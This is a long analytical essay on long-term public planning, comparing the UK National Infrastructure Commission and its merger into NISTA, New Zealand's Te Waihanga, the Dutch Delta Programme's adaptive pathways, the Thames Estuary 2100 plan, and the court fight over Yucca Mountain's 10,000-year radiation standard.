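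The commission could not reopen decisions that the government had already made or was about to make. This kept it out of old disputes, such as the one over airport capacity in south-east England, but it also forced the commission to build its plans around those decisions.

### Advice that had to fit a budget

The chancellor gave the commission a spending limit because an adviser that doesn't have to pay for its recommendations can easily recommend too much. HM Treasury's *Remit letter for National Infrastructure Commission (NIC)* (2016) required the commission's recommendations to fit within public infrastructure investment of 1.0 to 1.2 percent of GDP in each year from 2020 to 2050. That is roughly £30 billion to £36 billion a year in today's economy.

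Suppose projects already under way take up £28 billion of the £36 billion, leaving the commission £8 billion a year to allocate. If it wants a rail programme costing £5 billion a year and flood defences costing £4 billion, it has to scale one back and explain why.

The Treasury set the limit as a share of GDP because nobody can predict the public finances in 2045, and a percentage adjusts to the size of the economy. It originally proposed to apply the limit strictly for the first 5 to 10 years, when costs are easier to estimate, and more loosely after that. It also considered giving the commission several spending scenarios, or letting it exceed the limit by a small percentage for projects with major economic benefits.

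The law firm BCLP asked whether the commission would now start from what the country could currently afford and work backwards, instead of assessing what it needed. The objection is fair, because if needs exceed the spending limit, an assessment that stays within it may never show by how much. The commission could have addressed this by publishing a second list that ignored the limit. But the limit also forced the commission to set priorities and made it harder for ministers to dismiss its advice as unaffordable.

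A bigger weakness was that the limit bound only the commission. The Treasury called it "a planning guideline, and not a commitment by government" in its letter, so a chancellor could accept the advice and then spend less. The Dutch Delta Programme, by contrast, is a long-term plan with its own fund. The limit also changed quickly for something meant to cover 30 years. In October 2021, HM Treasury's *Remit letter to the National Infrastructure Commission* (2021) raised it to between 1.1 and 1.3 percent for 2025 to 2055. The increase is worth about £3 billion a year in today's economy.

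### Why 30 years for assets that last a century?

Some respondents to the commission's consultation wanted it to look 80 to 100 years ahead for flood defences. In its reply, also called *The National Infrastructure Assessment* (2016), the commission said ministers had told it to look up to 30 years ahead. It would count an asset's whole-life costs and benefits, including those after 2050, but would generally leave investments that might be needed after 2050 to later assessments.

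It makes sense to count benefits that arrive after year 30 without choosing projects that far ahead. If a flood barrier prevents the same amount of damage every year for 100 years, about 36 percent of the present value of its benefits comes after year 30 at the Treasury's discount rates. Ignoring those years would make many good projects look bad. But deciding in 2018 which barriers to start building in 2060 would achieve little, because a later assessment could use better information about sea levels and population.

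The argument only works if someone keeps writing the assessments. A body that looks 30 years ahead can safely leave the more distant decisions for later because it starts again every five years, and it can't rely on that if it might close after its second assessment.

### The missing statute

Ministers originally intended to establish the commission in law. Their response to the consultation, also titled *National Infrastructure Commission* (2016), promised legislation "as soon as parliamentary time allows". Respondents often suggested the OBR as a model. Hands (2016), in *Thursday 19th May 2016*, confirmed the plan to Parliament, and the government announced a Neighbourhood Planning and Infrastructure Bill to carry it out.

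Four months later the bill appeared as the Neighbourhood Planning Bill, without the commission (The Construction Index, *Where now for the National Infrastructure Commission?*, 2016). In answer to a question in the House of Lords, the government said that leaving the commission out allowed the bill to focus on "essential planning measures" (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the HM Treasury*). That doesn't explain why ministers no longer considered the commission essential. Osborne had lost his job in July, after the Brexit referendum, and his successor, Philip Hammond, may have cared less about the project.

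In October 2016 Hammond announced that the commission would become an executive agency of the Treasury, with a charter instead of a statute. The change took effect in 2017. According to the project managers' association APM, business groups including the CBI and the British Chambers of Commerce wrote to Hammond asking for a statutory body. A planning lawyer quoted in Out-Law's *Expert calls for reassurance after UK drops infrastructure provisions from bill* called the provisions' omission from the bill "a surprise", given the cross-party support for a statutory body since Armitt's review in 2013.

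| | Planned statute | Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public body separate from the Treasury | Agency of the Treasury |
| Government's deadline to respond | 12 months, by law | 12 months, by promise |
| Information from departments | Legal power to obtain it | Promise to share it |
| Regulators | Must have regard to accepted recommendations | No such duty |
| Closing the commission | Parliament would have to change the law | Ministers could decide |

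The charter described the commission as "a permanent body", but it could not stop a later government from closing the commission. The lack of a statute probably made little difference to the commission's daily work for most of its life, since ministers could have rejected its advice even if it had one.

### Advice accepted and advice overtaken

The commission published its first assessment in July 2018. Within three months, the government had asked it for two studies that the assessment had called for, on regulation and resilience. According to a summary published by Mondaq, the government also took up the commission's later recommendations on transport in city regions in its 2025 strategy and funded new transport investment. Ministers can easily request another study, so the transport funding is the better example of the commission's influence, although city leaders might have obtained some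 of that money anyway.

In *Lessons learnt* (2019), the commission also reviewed how it had produced the first assessment. It had spent £1.7 million on outside modelling and evidence. In a survey, 95 percent of the respondents who felt able to comment agreed that the assessment was forward-looking. But the respondents had taken part in the process, and the survey does not show whether the assessment changed what the government built.

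The most damaging episode came on 4 October 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, cancelled all of High Speed 2 (HS2) beyond Birmingham. The railway had been planned to run from London via Birmingham to the north of England. According to Rail Business Daily, Armitt, who by then chaired the commission, said that HS2 "had been planned for almost 15 years" and that cancelling the northern legs left a major gap in Britain's rail strategy.

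The commission was due to publish its second assessment two weeks later and had based the rail section on the government's existing long-term plan. APM described the published version as "hastily rewritten". When the assessment came out, Armitt said ministers had replaced a long-term strategy with "a collection of rail projects at various stages of maturity" (Gayne, 2023). The following May, the commission warned that links between Birmingham and Manchester would remain poor, according to The Independent's *Northern cities will ‘remain poorly served’ by rail, Government advisers warn*.

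Cancelling the northern legs may still have been the right decision. Costs had risen sharply, and the UK Government argued that the project's relative benefits were shrinking and that other transport needs were more pressing. A long planning horizon does not justify finishing a project that has become poor value. But the rules were lopsided, because the commission had to treat HS2 as settled while ministers could drop it at any time. The duty to respond did not help, since it applied only after the commission had made a recommendation. A rule similar to the OBR's fiscal lock, requiring ministers to let the commission publish an assessment before they cancelled a project of this size, would have been more useful.

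### Planning and delivery under one roof

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to merge the commission with the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, the government's centre of expertise on delivering major projects. The two became the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA). Building's *Project delivery functions to be transferred from Cabinet Office to the Treasury* describes NISTA as a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office under a minister, Darren Jones. The commission's ten members became an advisory council, according to NISTA. The merger needed no vote in Parliament because no law had created the commission.

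The Treasury argued that bringing "strategy and delivery under one roof" would address problems that had held back growth for decades, as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Government launches new body to “get a grip” on infrastructure delays*. The argument has some merit. Planners who never have to manage a late or over-budget project are likely to keep underestimating the time and money that projects need, and people who manage projects often discover too late that the project was the wrong choice.

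The Construction Index harshly criticised both bodies. It argued that the commission had failed because governments so easily ignored its recommendations, that it had lost its independence when it became a Treasury agency in 2017, and that the merger weakened independence further. The first criticism is a little unfair, since the commission never had the power to make anyone follow its advice. The concern about independence is stronger, because the commission could publish a report that embarrassed the chancellor without any department's clearance, whereas NISTA answers directly to ministers.

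In June 2025 the government published a 10-year infrastructure strategy with at least £725 billion of funding over the decade, according to UK Parliament's *UK Infrastructure* (2025). HM Treasury introduced it by complaining that investment had been "too erratic and too low", much the same complaint that had led to the commission's creation ten years earlier.

The new planning horizon is 10 years instead of 30, but it comes with funding. A construction company deciding whether to train more engineers will probably learn more from a funded 10-year plan than from a non-binding 30-year assessment. But 10 years is too short for the largest projects, such as HS2, which had already taken longer than that when Sunak cut it back.

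The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) gave the Treasury Committee a mostly favourable account of NISTA's first year. It praised a public list of planned projects, which NISTA intends to update every six months. The list had grown from £530 billion to £718 billion of work. NISTA had also cut the number of major projects under central scrutiny from over 200 to just over 80, to concentrate on the most complex ones.

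The engineers were less impressed with NISTA as an adviser. They said it lacked the commission's independence, and that it was unclear whether its Council of Expert Advisers had kept all the benefits of the old arrangement. The national assessment did "not appear to have been carried forward". They regarded the strategy's first scheduled revision, in 2027, as a key test, and said it was unclear how anyone would monitor progress after that.

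Members of the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) earn their living from infrastructure, so they naturally like long lists of projects and dislike cancellations. Their criticism of the lost independence is more credible because the new arrangement otherwise gives them much of what they wanted.

### New Zealand's statutory commission

New Zealand has the kind of law that Britain dropped. The *New Zealand Infrastructure Commission/Te Waihanga Act 2019* created a commission that must report on the country's infrastructure needs and priorities for the next 30 years. It must send the minister a new draft within four and a half years of its last report. The minister has 90 days to comment, and the commission must consider the comments but can reject them. The government then has 180 days to present its response to Parliament. The time around a general election does not count, so an incoming government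 does not have to respond in its first weeks. The commission can also demand information from most public bodies, including local councils.

The first strategy from Te Waihanga, New Zealand's infrastructure commission, made 68 recommendations in 2022 (RNZ, *Infrastructure Commission releases first long-term strategy*, 2022). Its National Infrastructure Plan of February 2026 made only 16. In June, the government fully supported 13 of them and supported the other three "in principle" (Te Waihanga, *Government responds to National Infrastructure Plan*, 2026).

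The New Zealand Government's support for the plan is less impressive than it sounds. *Government responds to Infrastructure Plan* (2026) says that 11 of the recommendations reflect work already under way. Two of the three that won only partial support would have made governments announce their funding plans further ahead and adopt multi-year budgets. These two would most limit a future finance minister. The next step on both is a report to Cabinet in June 2027 that sets out options (Engineering New Zealand, 2026).

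New Zealand also approaches spending limits differently. The British commission had to fit its advice into a share of GDP that the Treasury had chosen. The first recommendation in Te Waihanga's *Recommendations for long-term system shifts* is that the New Zealand commission's independent assessment of need should inform how much the government sets aside for investment. The government supported this, and its Treasury will advise on the commission's 30-year forecast when preparing the 2027 budget. The finance minister can still choose a lower figure, but the public will be able to compare it with the estimate of need.

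New Zealand's government is also transferring work from the Treasury to its infrastructure commission, Te Waihanga. Since 2 November 2026 a new process has checked major projects before ministers commit money, according to Te Waihanga's *2025–2026 Annual Report published* (2026), and the commission has taken over responsibility for the infrastructure decisions. New Zealand is bringing planning and project scrutiny closer together, as Britain wanted to do, but in a body outside the Treasury. This suggests that Britain could have had the benefits of a merger and kept an independent assessment.

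New Zealand's opposition Labour and Green parties wrote forewords to the government's response to the country's new infrastructure plan. Threlfall (2026), in *Why New Zealand's new infrastructure plan is likely to survive political cycles*, calls this unprecedented. Only three years earlier, a new government had scrapped its predecessor's water reforms. Threlfall's optimism may be premature, since Britain's commission also had cross-party support at the start. The article also appeared on the website of the Institution of Civil Engineers, which had helped with the plan. In August a minister announced the first steps on reforming transport funding and, in the same speech, called the governing National Party "the Party of Infrastructure" (New Zealand Government, *Speech*, 2026).

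New Zealand's law would not stop a determined government, because Parliament can repeal it by an ordinary majority. A similar law might not have saved the British commission, since Labour won a large majority in 2024. But to repeal it, ministers would have had to explain to Parliament what would happen to the 30-year assessment, and members could have insisted that NISTA or someone else continue it.

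## The Dutch Delta Programme: planning to 2100 with scheduled revisions

The Dutch Delta Programme is the national plan for preventing floods, securing fresh water and adapting land use to the climate in a country where millions of people live below sea level. Its scenarios run to 2100 and beyond. Unlike Britain's infrastructure commission, which looked 30 years ahead, it has a statute and its own money. Its planners work out which decisions can wait and what would show that they can't wait any longer, rather than trying to settle in 2026 what the country should build in 2080.

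### A commissioner, a fund and a yearly report

A storm surge in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The government responded with the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm surge barriers that took over 40 years to finish. In 2008 a state committee advised the government to prepare for sea-level rise before the next disaster. The Delta Programme began in 2010, and the Delta Act has been its legal basis since 2012.

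A Delta Commissioner, currently Co Verdaas, proposes measures but cannot order anyone to carry them out. The commissioner draws up the proposals with ministries, provinces, municipalities and the water authorities, which are regional bodies that raise their own taxes and maintain most of the dikes. Every year on budget day, the minister must present the programme to parliament together with the cabinet's reply to the commissioner's advice (Ministerie van IenW, *Aanbieding Deltaprogramma 2026 en conceptkabinetsreactie DP2026 aan RFL*, 2025), so members see the advice, the reply and the budget on the same day.

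The programme combines several dates:

| Part | Date or interval |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 2050, 2100 and later |
| Flood protection standard | Dikes must meet it by 2050 |
| Delta Fund | Budget for the next 14 years |
| Revision of the main strategies | Every 6 years |
| Programme and progress report | Every year |

The Delta Fund holds about €27.3 billion for 2026 to 2039, or just over €1.9 billion a year, according to the 2026 edition of the Deltaprogramma. Only €12 billion of this is for the programme's own goals, since the fund also pays for maintenance and water quality. The government resets the 14-year budget every year, so the later amounts are intentions that a future cabinet can change. They still give the water authorities a better basis for planning than a one-year budget would.

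The protection standard starts from the individual. By 2050, nobody living behind the main dikes should face a yearly risk of dying in a flood greater than 1 in 100,000. To turn this into a requirement for a dike, engineers multiply two probabilities:

yearly risk of death = yearly chance of a flood × chance of dying if it happens

Where a resident would have a 1 percent chance of dying in a flood, after allowing for evacuation, the yearly chance of a flood must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The law sets stricter limits where a flood could kill many people at once or do great economic damage.

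### How adaptive pathways work

A legal standard for 2050 does not settle what to do about the sea level of 2100, which nobody knows. For this the programme uses what it calls adaptive delta management, or "taking the right steps at the right time" in the words of Delta Programme's *The approach*. Its best-known technique is adaptive pathways, which the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2013. It works like this:

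1. List the measures that could deal with the problem. Around Rotterdam, planners could raise the dikes, change how they operate the Maeslant storm surge barrier, or replace it.
2. For each measure, find the sea level at which it stops working well enough. This is a height and not a year, because a dike's performance depends on the water in front of it, whenever that water arrives.
3. Map which measures can follow which. Letting the Maeslant barrier close only at a higher water level would reduce wear, for example, but the dikes behind it would then have to be stronger, and someone would have to keep land free for them.
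4. Choose signals to watch, and set a trigger for each decision that leaves enough time to plan and build.
5. Take early only the steps that will soon be necessary or that keep later options open, such as reserving land.

The map usually looks like a railway diagram, with sea level along the horizontal axis and a line for each measure. Each line ends at the sea level where the measure stops working, and planners have to switch to another measure before then. A cheap measure may be a poor choice if planners can't switch from it to another one.

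### A fixed trigger and a moving date

Suppose a barrier works until the sea has risen 60 centimetres above its 2026 level, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. Engineers think the sea could rise by up to 10 millimetres a year, or 20 centimetres in that time. They therefore set the trigger for ordering a new barrier at 40 centimetres.

| | Sea rises 5 mm a year | Sea rises 10 mm a year |
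|---|---|---|
| Sea reaches the trigger (40 cm) | 2106 | 2066 |
| New barrier is ready | 2126 | 2086 |
| Old barrier reaches its limit (60 cm) | 2146 | 2086 |

With the same trigger, the decision comes 40 years sooner if the sea rises faster. If a plan fixed the decision for 2080 instead, the country would order a barrier 26 years before it had to under the slower rise, and the barrier would arrive 14 years late under the faster one.

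However, the trigger rests on the assumption that the sea will never rise by more than 10 millimetres a year. If the rise sped up to 20 millimetres a year just after the sea reached the trigger, the old barrier would reach its limit in 10 years and the country would spend another 10 without adequate protection. To guard against that, engineers would have to lower the trigger to 20 centimetres. So a trigger needs its own review whenever scientists revise their estimates of how fast conditions could change, and this would be even more important for a trigger based on AI capability.

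Planners also have to notice the change early enough to respond. The sea off the Dutch coast has risen by roughly 3 millimetres a year in recent decades, but wind can shift a single year's average by several centimetres, so an acceleration may take many years to show clearly. According to *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea level rise hazards* (2025), large uncertainties will probably remain for decades, and a rapid acceleration is possible throughout that time. The paper recommends research into how much early-warning systems could help policymakers, which suggests that the signals in step 4 are the least developed part of the method.

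### London's version

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, used the same approach in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan of 2012. The plan covers the tidal Thames, including the Thames Barrier, which has protected London since the early 1980s. The agency expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but checked that the plan could be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. It postponed choosing between upgrading the barrier and building a new one further downstream, because that decision could wait until about 2050.

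The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the flood walls and how often the barrier closes. It carries out a shorter review every five years and a full one every ten. Engineers need time between closures for maintenance, and the agency treats about 50 closures a year as the most the barrier can reliably manage.

Closures are also a noisy measure of sea-level rise. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly to make room for river floodwater rather than to keep out high tides. Planners who took that winter as proof of faster sea-level rise might have ordered a new barrier decades too early.

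The first full review led to an updated plan in 2023, which brought two deadlines forward:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise flood walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the long-term replacement or upgrade | About 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the barrier open during more high tides, which limits closures as the sea rises. Councils and riverside landowners bear part of the cost, and they now have 27 years from the update, instead of 42, to raise the walls.

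This is a good example of a long-term plan being corrected, in large part because a scheduled review required the agency to redo its calculations while the barrier was still working well. A plan with triggers but no review dates would have depended on someone deciding, in a year with no flood, to check the old assumptions. Moving a deadline from 2065 to 2050 is also easier than paying for the walls, and the real test of the update will be whether the walls are funded when payment is due.

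### Faster sea-level rise and two Dutch revisions

The Dutch programme can respond to new findings between scheduled revisions. A Signal Group of experts from the national weather service, the statistics office and several research institutes advises the commissioner on them every year. According to the Delta Programme, the group's warning that sea-level rise might be accelerating led the minister to start a research programme in 2019. The first six-yearly revision, in 2020, concluded that the country needed to prepare policy for the years after 2050 as well.

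The weather service's 2023 scenarios project roughly 25 centimetres to 1.2 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, though the service could not rule out 2.5 metres. Researchers first explored three broad responses: strengthening the present defences, building new ones further out to sea, and adapting the land to more water. They later added a fourth, which uses natural processes such as the build-up of sand and silt. They have also studied how far the present strategy could be extended, and how the speed of sea-level rise would affect the timing of each decision.

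The second revision began in mid-2023, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a notice from HHNK, a water authority north of Amsterdam. In July 2025, during the revision, Verdaas wrote to the minister that the existing Delta Works would last for decades and that the country fortunately still had some time to prepare for new ones.

The results, which Verdaas handed over in September 2026, were more urgent. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) reports that the climate is changing faster than planners expected and that the Netherlands cannot carry on as before. According to the revision, preparations to replace the Maeslant barrier should start now. It also recommends large new pumps at IJmuiden, west of Amsterdam, to move river water into a higher sea, and says the government should reserve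 land soon to widen rivers at bottlenecks.

Starting to prepare for replacing the storm surge barriers is different from deciding to build. The barriers will reach the end of their lives in the second half of this century, according to the summary of the 2027 programme by Deltaprogramma (2026). If a replacement took 40 years, like the original Delta Works, the country would have to start by 2030 to have it ready in 2070. Part of the choice at Rotterdam is whether to keep the open connection between the rivers and the sea, which would affect the whole port, and the commissioner does not claim to know the answer yet.

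The programme's partners have sorted their choices into those they need to make now, those they can leave until the next revision, and those that can wait longer. They have drawn up a development agenda and a research agenda to prepare for the later choices. According to Deltaprogramma (2026), these will cover extreme sea-level rise and changes in the rivers. The next revision is currently due in about 2032, which gives researchers a deadline for answers and makes it a little harder to keep postponing the choices.

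### Too little money

In 2025 the commissioner estimated that the programme's measures would cost about €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, give or take €4 billion, while about €29 billion was likely to be available. The gap of €9 billion was smaller than the €13 billion estimated a year before, because a closer look at the dikes had reduced the amount of work expected. But costs keep rising, and over one year the estimates for 16 dike projects close to construction rose by about €415 million in total, as much as the dike programme's yearly budget.

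The cabinet set aside an extra €1 billion for dikes up to 2036, but this did little to close the overall gap because the money came from a part of the fund that the commissioner had already counted. The cabinet also did not fully compensate the fund for higher wages and prices, so inflation reduces what a fixed 14-year budget can buy.

Dutch public bodies together spend about 1 percent of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, on flood defences, fresh water and adaptation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, reports that Verdaas thinks this must rise to at least 2 percent, and that even then the country will not avoid all the damage. A water commissioner can be expected to ask for a bigger budget. But the Dutch arrangement at least makes the shortfall public, whereas Britain's infrastructure commission had to fit its advice within the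 Treasury's limit.

### Late dikes

The programme expects the share of people with the basic level of flood protection to rise from 80 percent in 2020 to 83 percent in 2030. That would leave 17 percentage points to gain in the following 20 years. Of the 1,590 kilometres of dikes that need strengthening, about 1,400 remain, so the water authorities and the state would have to strengthen an average of 56 kilometres a year until 2050.

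In November 2025 the minister nevertheless told parliament, in answers published in the official gazette (Officiële bekendmakingen), that dike works were generally on schedule for 1 January 2050 and that the largest risks were being addressed first, but conceded that progress and efficiency needed attention. Reinforcing the worst dikes first can reduce the danger faster than the number of kilometres completed suggests, but meeting the deadline still requires a much faster pace.

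In later answers on the site 1848, the minister blamed delays on extra research, consultation with residents and staff shortages at the authorities that issue permits. The commissioner's 2025 report also mentions rules on nitrogen and chemical pollution, and high inflation in the cost of building water defences. None of these problems comes from adaptive planning, because the dike programme has a fixed legal deadline, though that deadline has not kept the work on time.

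### When waiting becomes neglect

The freshwater programme has a different weakness, which is delay. The Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined measures from the programme's first phase (2015 to 2021) and found that nearly three quarters fell behind schedule. Its report *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026) concludes that delay is making the measures more expensive and letting damage build up, and that the minister provides too little direction. The commissioner's office replies, in effect, that measures from the current phase worked during the drought of summer 2026 and that the shortages would have been considerably worse without them. Both can be true, but the court's assessment is more independent because the office is judging its own programme.

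Adaptive planning can make such delays easier to excuse. A minister who wants to save money can say, often correctly, that the sea has not reached the trigger. But the method justifies waiting only if someone takes the small steps that keep later options open, and those steps have costs today and few visible benefits.

Land is the hardest case. If the present strategy continues, about two thirds of the main flood defences will need strengthening again after 2050, according to a minister's answers published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. Higher dikes are usually wider too. The Netherlands has 18 million people, 5 million more than in 1976, and is short of housing, so a municipality has good reasons to build on the strip beside a dike. Building there removes the option of widening the dike onto that land, even if the sea has not risen.

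The programme has tried to represent future residents in these choices. Since April 2025 an ambassador for the future has worked for the ministry, the Delta commissioner and the national water agency, using a method for identifying who will later bear the burdens of each choice. The role is advisory, like the Welsh commissioner's, but has no statute or separate office. A legal deadline for reserving the land would probably protect future residents better, because the municipality would then have to refuse the houses while it still could.

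## Yucca Mountain: a 10,000-year limit overturned in court

A nuclear waste repository is hard to correct once it is sealed, unlike the Dutch plans for 2100, which planners can correct every six years. Regulators therefore have to decide in advance how long a repository must keep people safe. For Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in the Nevada desert, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose 10,000 years, about twice as long as recorded history. In 2004 a court struck down that limit because Congress had told the agency to follow scientific advice that pointed to a much longer period. EPA then extended the standard to a million years, but the repository has never opened.

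### Waste that outlasts its containers

In 1982 Congress made the federal government responsible for permanently disposing of waste from nuclear power plants and weapons production. Five years later Congress told the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain, because investigating three sites had become slow and expensive. The department planned to put 70,000 metric tons of waste in metal containers in tunnels about 300 metres below the surface and about 300 metres above the water table.

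The containers will eventually corrode. Water seeping through the rock can then carry radioactive material down to the groundwater. The groundwater flows south towards Amargosa Valley, where people pump it for drinking and irrigation. The amount of each material left by then depends on its half-life, the time in which half of it decays. The table uses half-lives from the introduction to a 1995 report published by the National Academies Press, and leaves out new material that forms as other substances decay.

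| Material | Half-life | Left after 10,000 years | Left after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | Practically none | Practically none |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,360 years | 75 percent | Practically none |
| Neptunium-237 | 2.2 million years | 99.7 percent | 73 percent |
| Iodine-129 | 17 million years | 99.96 percent | 96 percent |

A container that lasts 10,000 years therefore solves the problem of caesium, but only postpones the release of neptunium and iodine.

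### Why 10,000 years?

In 1992 Congress ordered EPA to write a radiation standard for Yucca Mountain, "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) required the Energy Department to show that, for 10,000 years, the repository would expose a hypothetical resident living about 18 kilometres south of it to no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year. (Americans receive an average of about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The department also had to calculate and publish the highest dose after 10,000 years, but the standard set no limit on that dose.

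EPA relied heavily on precedent. Its general standard for nuclear waste already covered 10,000 years, as did many foreign programmes and EPA's rules for injecting hazardous waste into wells. These precedents were not fully independent, because EPA had chosen 10,000 years for the wells partly to match the nuclear rules.

EPA had a good argument for the 10,000-year period in its general standard. When it looked only 1,000 years ahead, every type of site it analysed seemed to contain the waste about equally well, so the shorter period could not separate good sites from bad ones. A useful test for any planning horizon is whether it is long enough to separate good options from bad ones, although this only sets a minimum.

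The agency's other main reason was that uncertainty grows the further ahead one predicts. Over hundreds of thousands of years the climate would pass through several ice ages, and humans might evolve. EPA doubted that anyone could model people's exposure to radiation over such a period reliably enough to decide whether to license a repository. It also thought a 10,000-year limit would make engineers concentrate on things they can control, such as the containers.

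The weakness of this limit was that the waste might reach populated areas after the limit ended. The Energy Department expected the containers to keep most of the radioactive material away from those areas for 10,000 years. EPA acknowledged that this finding alone seemed to call for a longer period, but decided that the uncertainty mattered more.

### The Academy's advice

In *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), a committee of the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. The greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, or even later. The committee judged that the geology of Yucca Mountain was stable enough for scientists to assess most physical aspects of the repository for about a million years. It recommended assessing whether the repository would meet the standard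 at the time of greatest risk, within that limit.

The committee thought human activity could be predicted with reasonable confidence for only decades, or at most a few hundred years, and recommended basing the calculation on present knowledge and cautious assumptions. This undermines part of EPA's case, because people's habits in the year 9,000 are about as unpredictable as their habits in the year 900,000. If regulators can assume present-day diets and wells for the first 10,000 years, they can also assume them for the years after that.

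The National Research Council committee left policymakers to decide what level of risk was acceptable. It also said that the choice of time period had policy aspects the committee had not addressed, and EPA's lawyers later relied on this remark.

### The ruling of 2004

Nevada and several environmental groups sued. They first had to show that the standard harmed somebody, which was difficult because the radiation might not arrive for thousands of years. They cited Ed Goedhart, who lived and worked 18 miles from the site. The court accepted that living next to land where the government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of radioactive waste was harm enough. People living in the year 200,000 benefited because a present-day neighbour shared their interest, but many future people have no such neighbour.

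In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the statutory phrase "based upon and consistent with" was ambiguous and left EPA some flexibility. But it found that EPA had "unabashedly rejected" the Academy's findings and adopted a 10,000-year limit that the Academy had specifically advised against. Publishing the projected doses beyond 10,000 years did not fix this, since even a very high dose would not have stopped the project. The court told EPA to write a new standard or ask Congress for permission to depart from the Academy's advice.

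Nevada also argued that 10,000 years was unreasonable in itself, but the court did not decide that question because it had no need to. It said the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the time of the highest dose and then adjusted for policy concerns. The ruling therefore depended mostly on Congress's wording. If the law had merely told EPA to take the Academy's advice into account, as Welsh public bodies must do with their guidance, the 10,000-year limit would probably have survived.

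The court rejected the other challenges to EPA's standard and to the choice of site. Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* reports that the energy secretary was "pleased" with the decision, while Nevada's attorney general said it had stopped the project.

### Two limits instead of one

EPA proposed a replacement in 2005 and issued a stricter version three years later, in EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). The limits are in millirem a year:

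| Years after disposal | 2001 rule | 2005 proposal | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | No limit | 350 | 100 |

The figure of 350 was the estimated difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley and Colorado. Many commenters objected that natural radiation levels don't show how much radiation a waste site can safely add, and EPA dropped the idea.

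Engineers run a model many times with different assumptions and get a range of doses. EPA had proposed to judge the results after 10,000 years by their median (the middle result), so that a few extreme results would not dominate, but it eventually adopted the mean for the whole period. Suppose 90 out of 100 runs give 10 millirem and the other 10 give 2,000. The median is 10 and the mean is 209, so the site would meet the final limit of 100 if judged by the median but fail if judged by the mean. The mean was the better choice, because a safety standard should reject a site with a one-in-ten chance of a 2,000-millirem dose.

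The limit of 100 millirem a year comes from international recommendations, which apply it to all man-made sources combined, except medical ones. National authorities typically allow waste disposal only 10 to 30 millirem of that total. EPA allowed Yucca Mountain the full amount because it judged other sources in the area negligible. By EPA's estimate, 100 millirem a year carries an annual risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 17,000, compared with about 1 in 116,000 at 15 millirem. The risk at 100 millirem is nearly six times the top of the range that the Academy's committee had suggested as a starting point, though EPA called the two comparable.

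EPA justified the higher limit mainly by the uncertainty of distant projections. This argument is weak on its own, since not knowing what dose people will receive does not make a higher dose more acceptable. Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, gave the Senate a better reason, which doesn't require anyone to care less about future people. The standard already applied to the dose received by an unusually exposed person, and Fri warned that also keeping the limit at 15 millirem a year for a million years "runs the risk of excessive conservatism".

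### Should the horizon reach the greatest harm?

The Academy's advice suggests a general rule, which is to make a planning horizon long enough to include the time of greatest harm. A shorter horizon can reward a design that only delays the harm. Here are two invented repositories:

| | Highest dose in the first 10,000 years | Highest dose ever | 2001 rule | Limit of 100 at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
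| Design A | 20 | 20 | Fails | Passes |
| Design B | 0 | 500, in year 200,000 | Passes | Fails |

The 2001 rule would have rejected the much safer design and licensed the other. The 2008 rule would reject both, because it kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. Budget reforms that move costs past the last year of a projection exploit the same kind of cutoff. Discounting future harm would make the problem worse, because even at 1 percent a year, a death 10,000 years from now counts for almost nothing.

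The main objection is false precision. A computer can calculate the dose in year 400,000 to several decimal places, but EPA warned that such figures are misleading. The agency tested this with a simplified model of the site, adjusted to give a mean dose of exactly 15 millirem at 10,000 years, and ran it forward to the time of the highest dose. The gap between low and high estimates (the 5th and 95th percentiles) grew roughly a hundredfold. The test assumed no more containers would fail after 10,000 years, so it probably understated the uncertainty.

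This is a strong reason to distrust a narrow pass. If a model projects a peak of 80 millirem against a limit of 100, the difference should not carry much weight. If it projects 1 millirem, the true dose could be 50 times higher and the site would still comply. The calculations can also identify very bad designs, since a projection of 50,000 millirem would be a good reason to look elsewhere. Most foreign regulators use them roughly this way, as indicators to weigh with other evidence. In 2008 Switzerland was the only country with a numerical standard for as long as a million years.

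Another objection is that regulators apply the peak-harm rule selectively. *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that policy on radioactive waste should consider how the government regulates all hazardous waste. Lead and cadmium never decay, yet regulators do not demand million-year projections for every landfill that contains them. This may mean that the nuclear standard is too strict or that the landfill rules are too lax.

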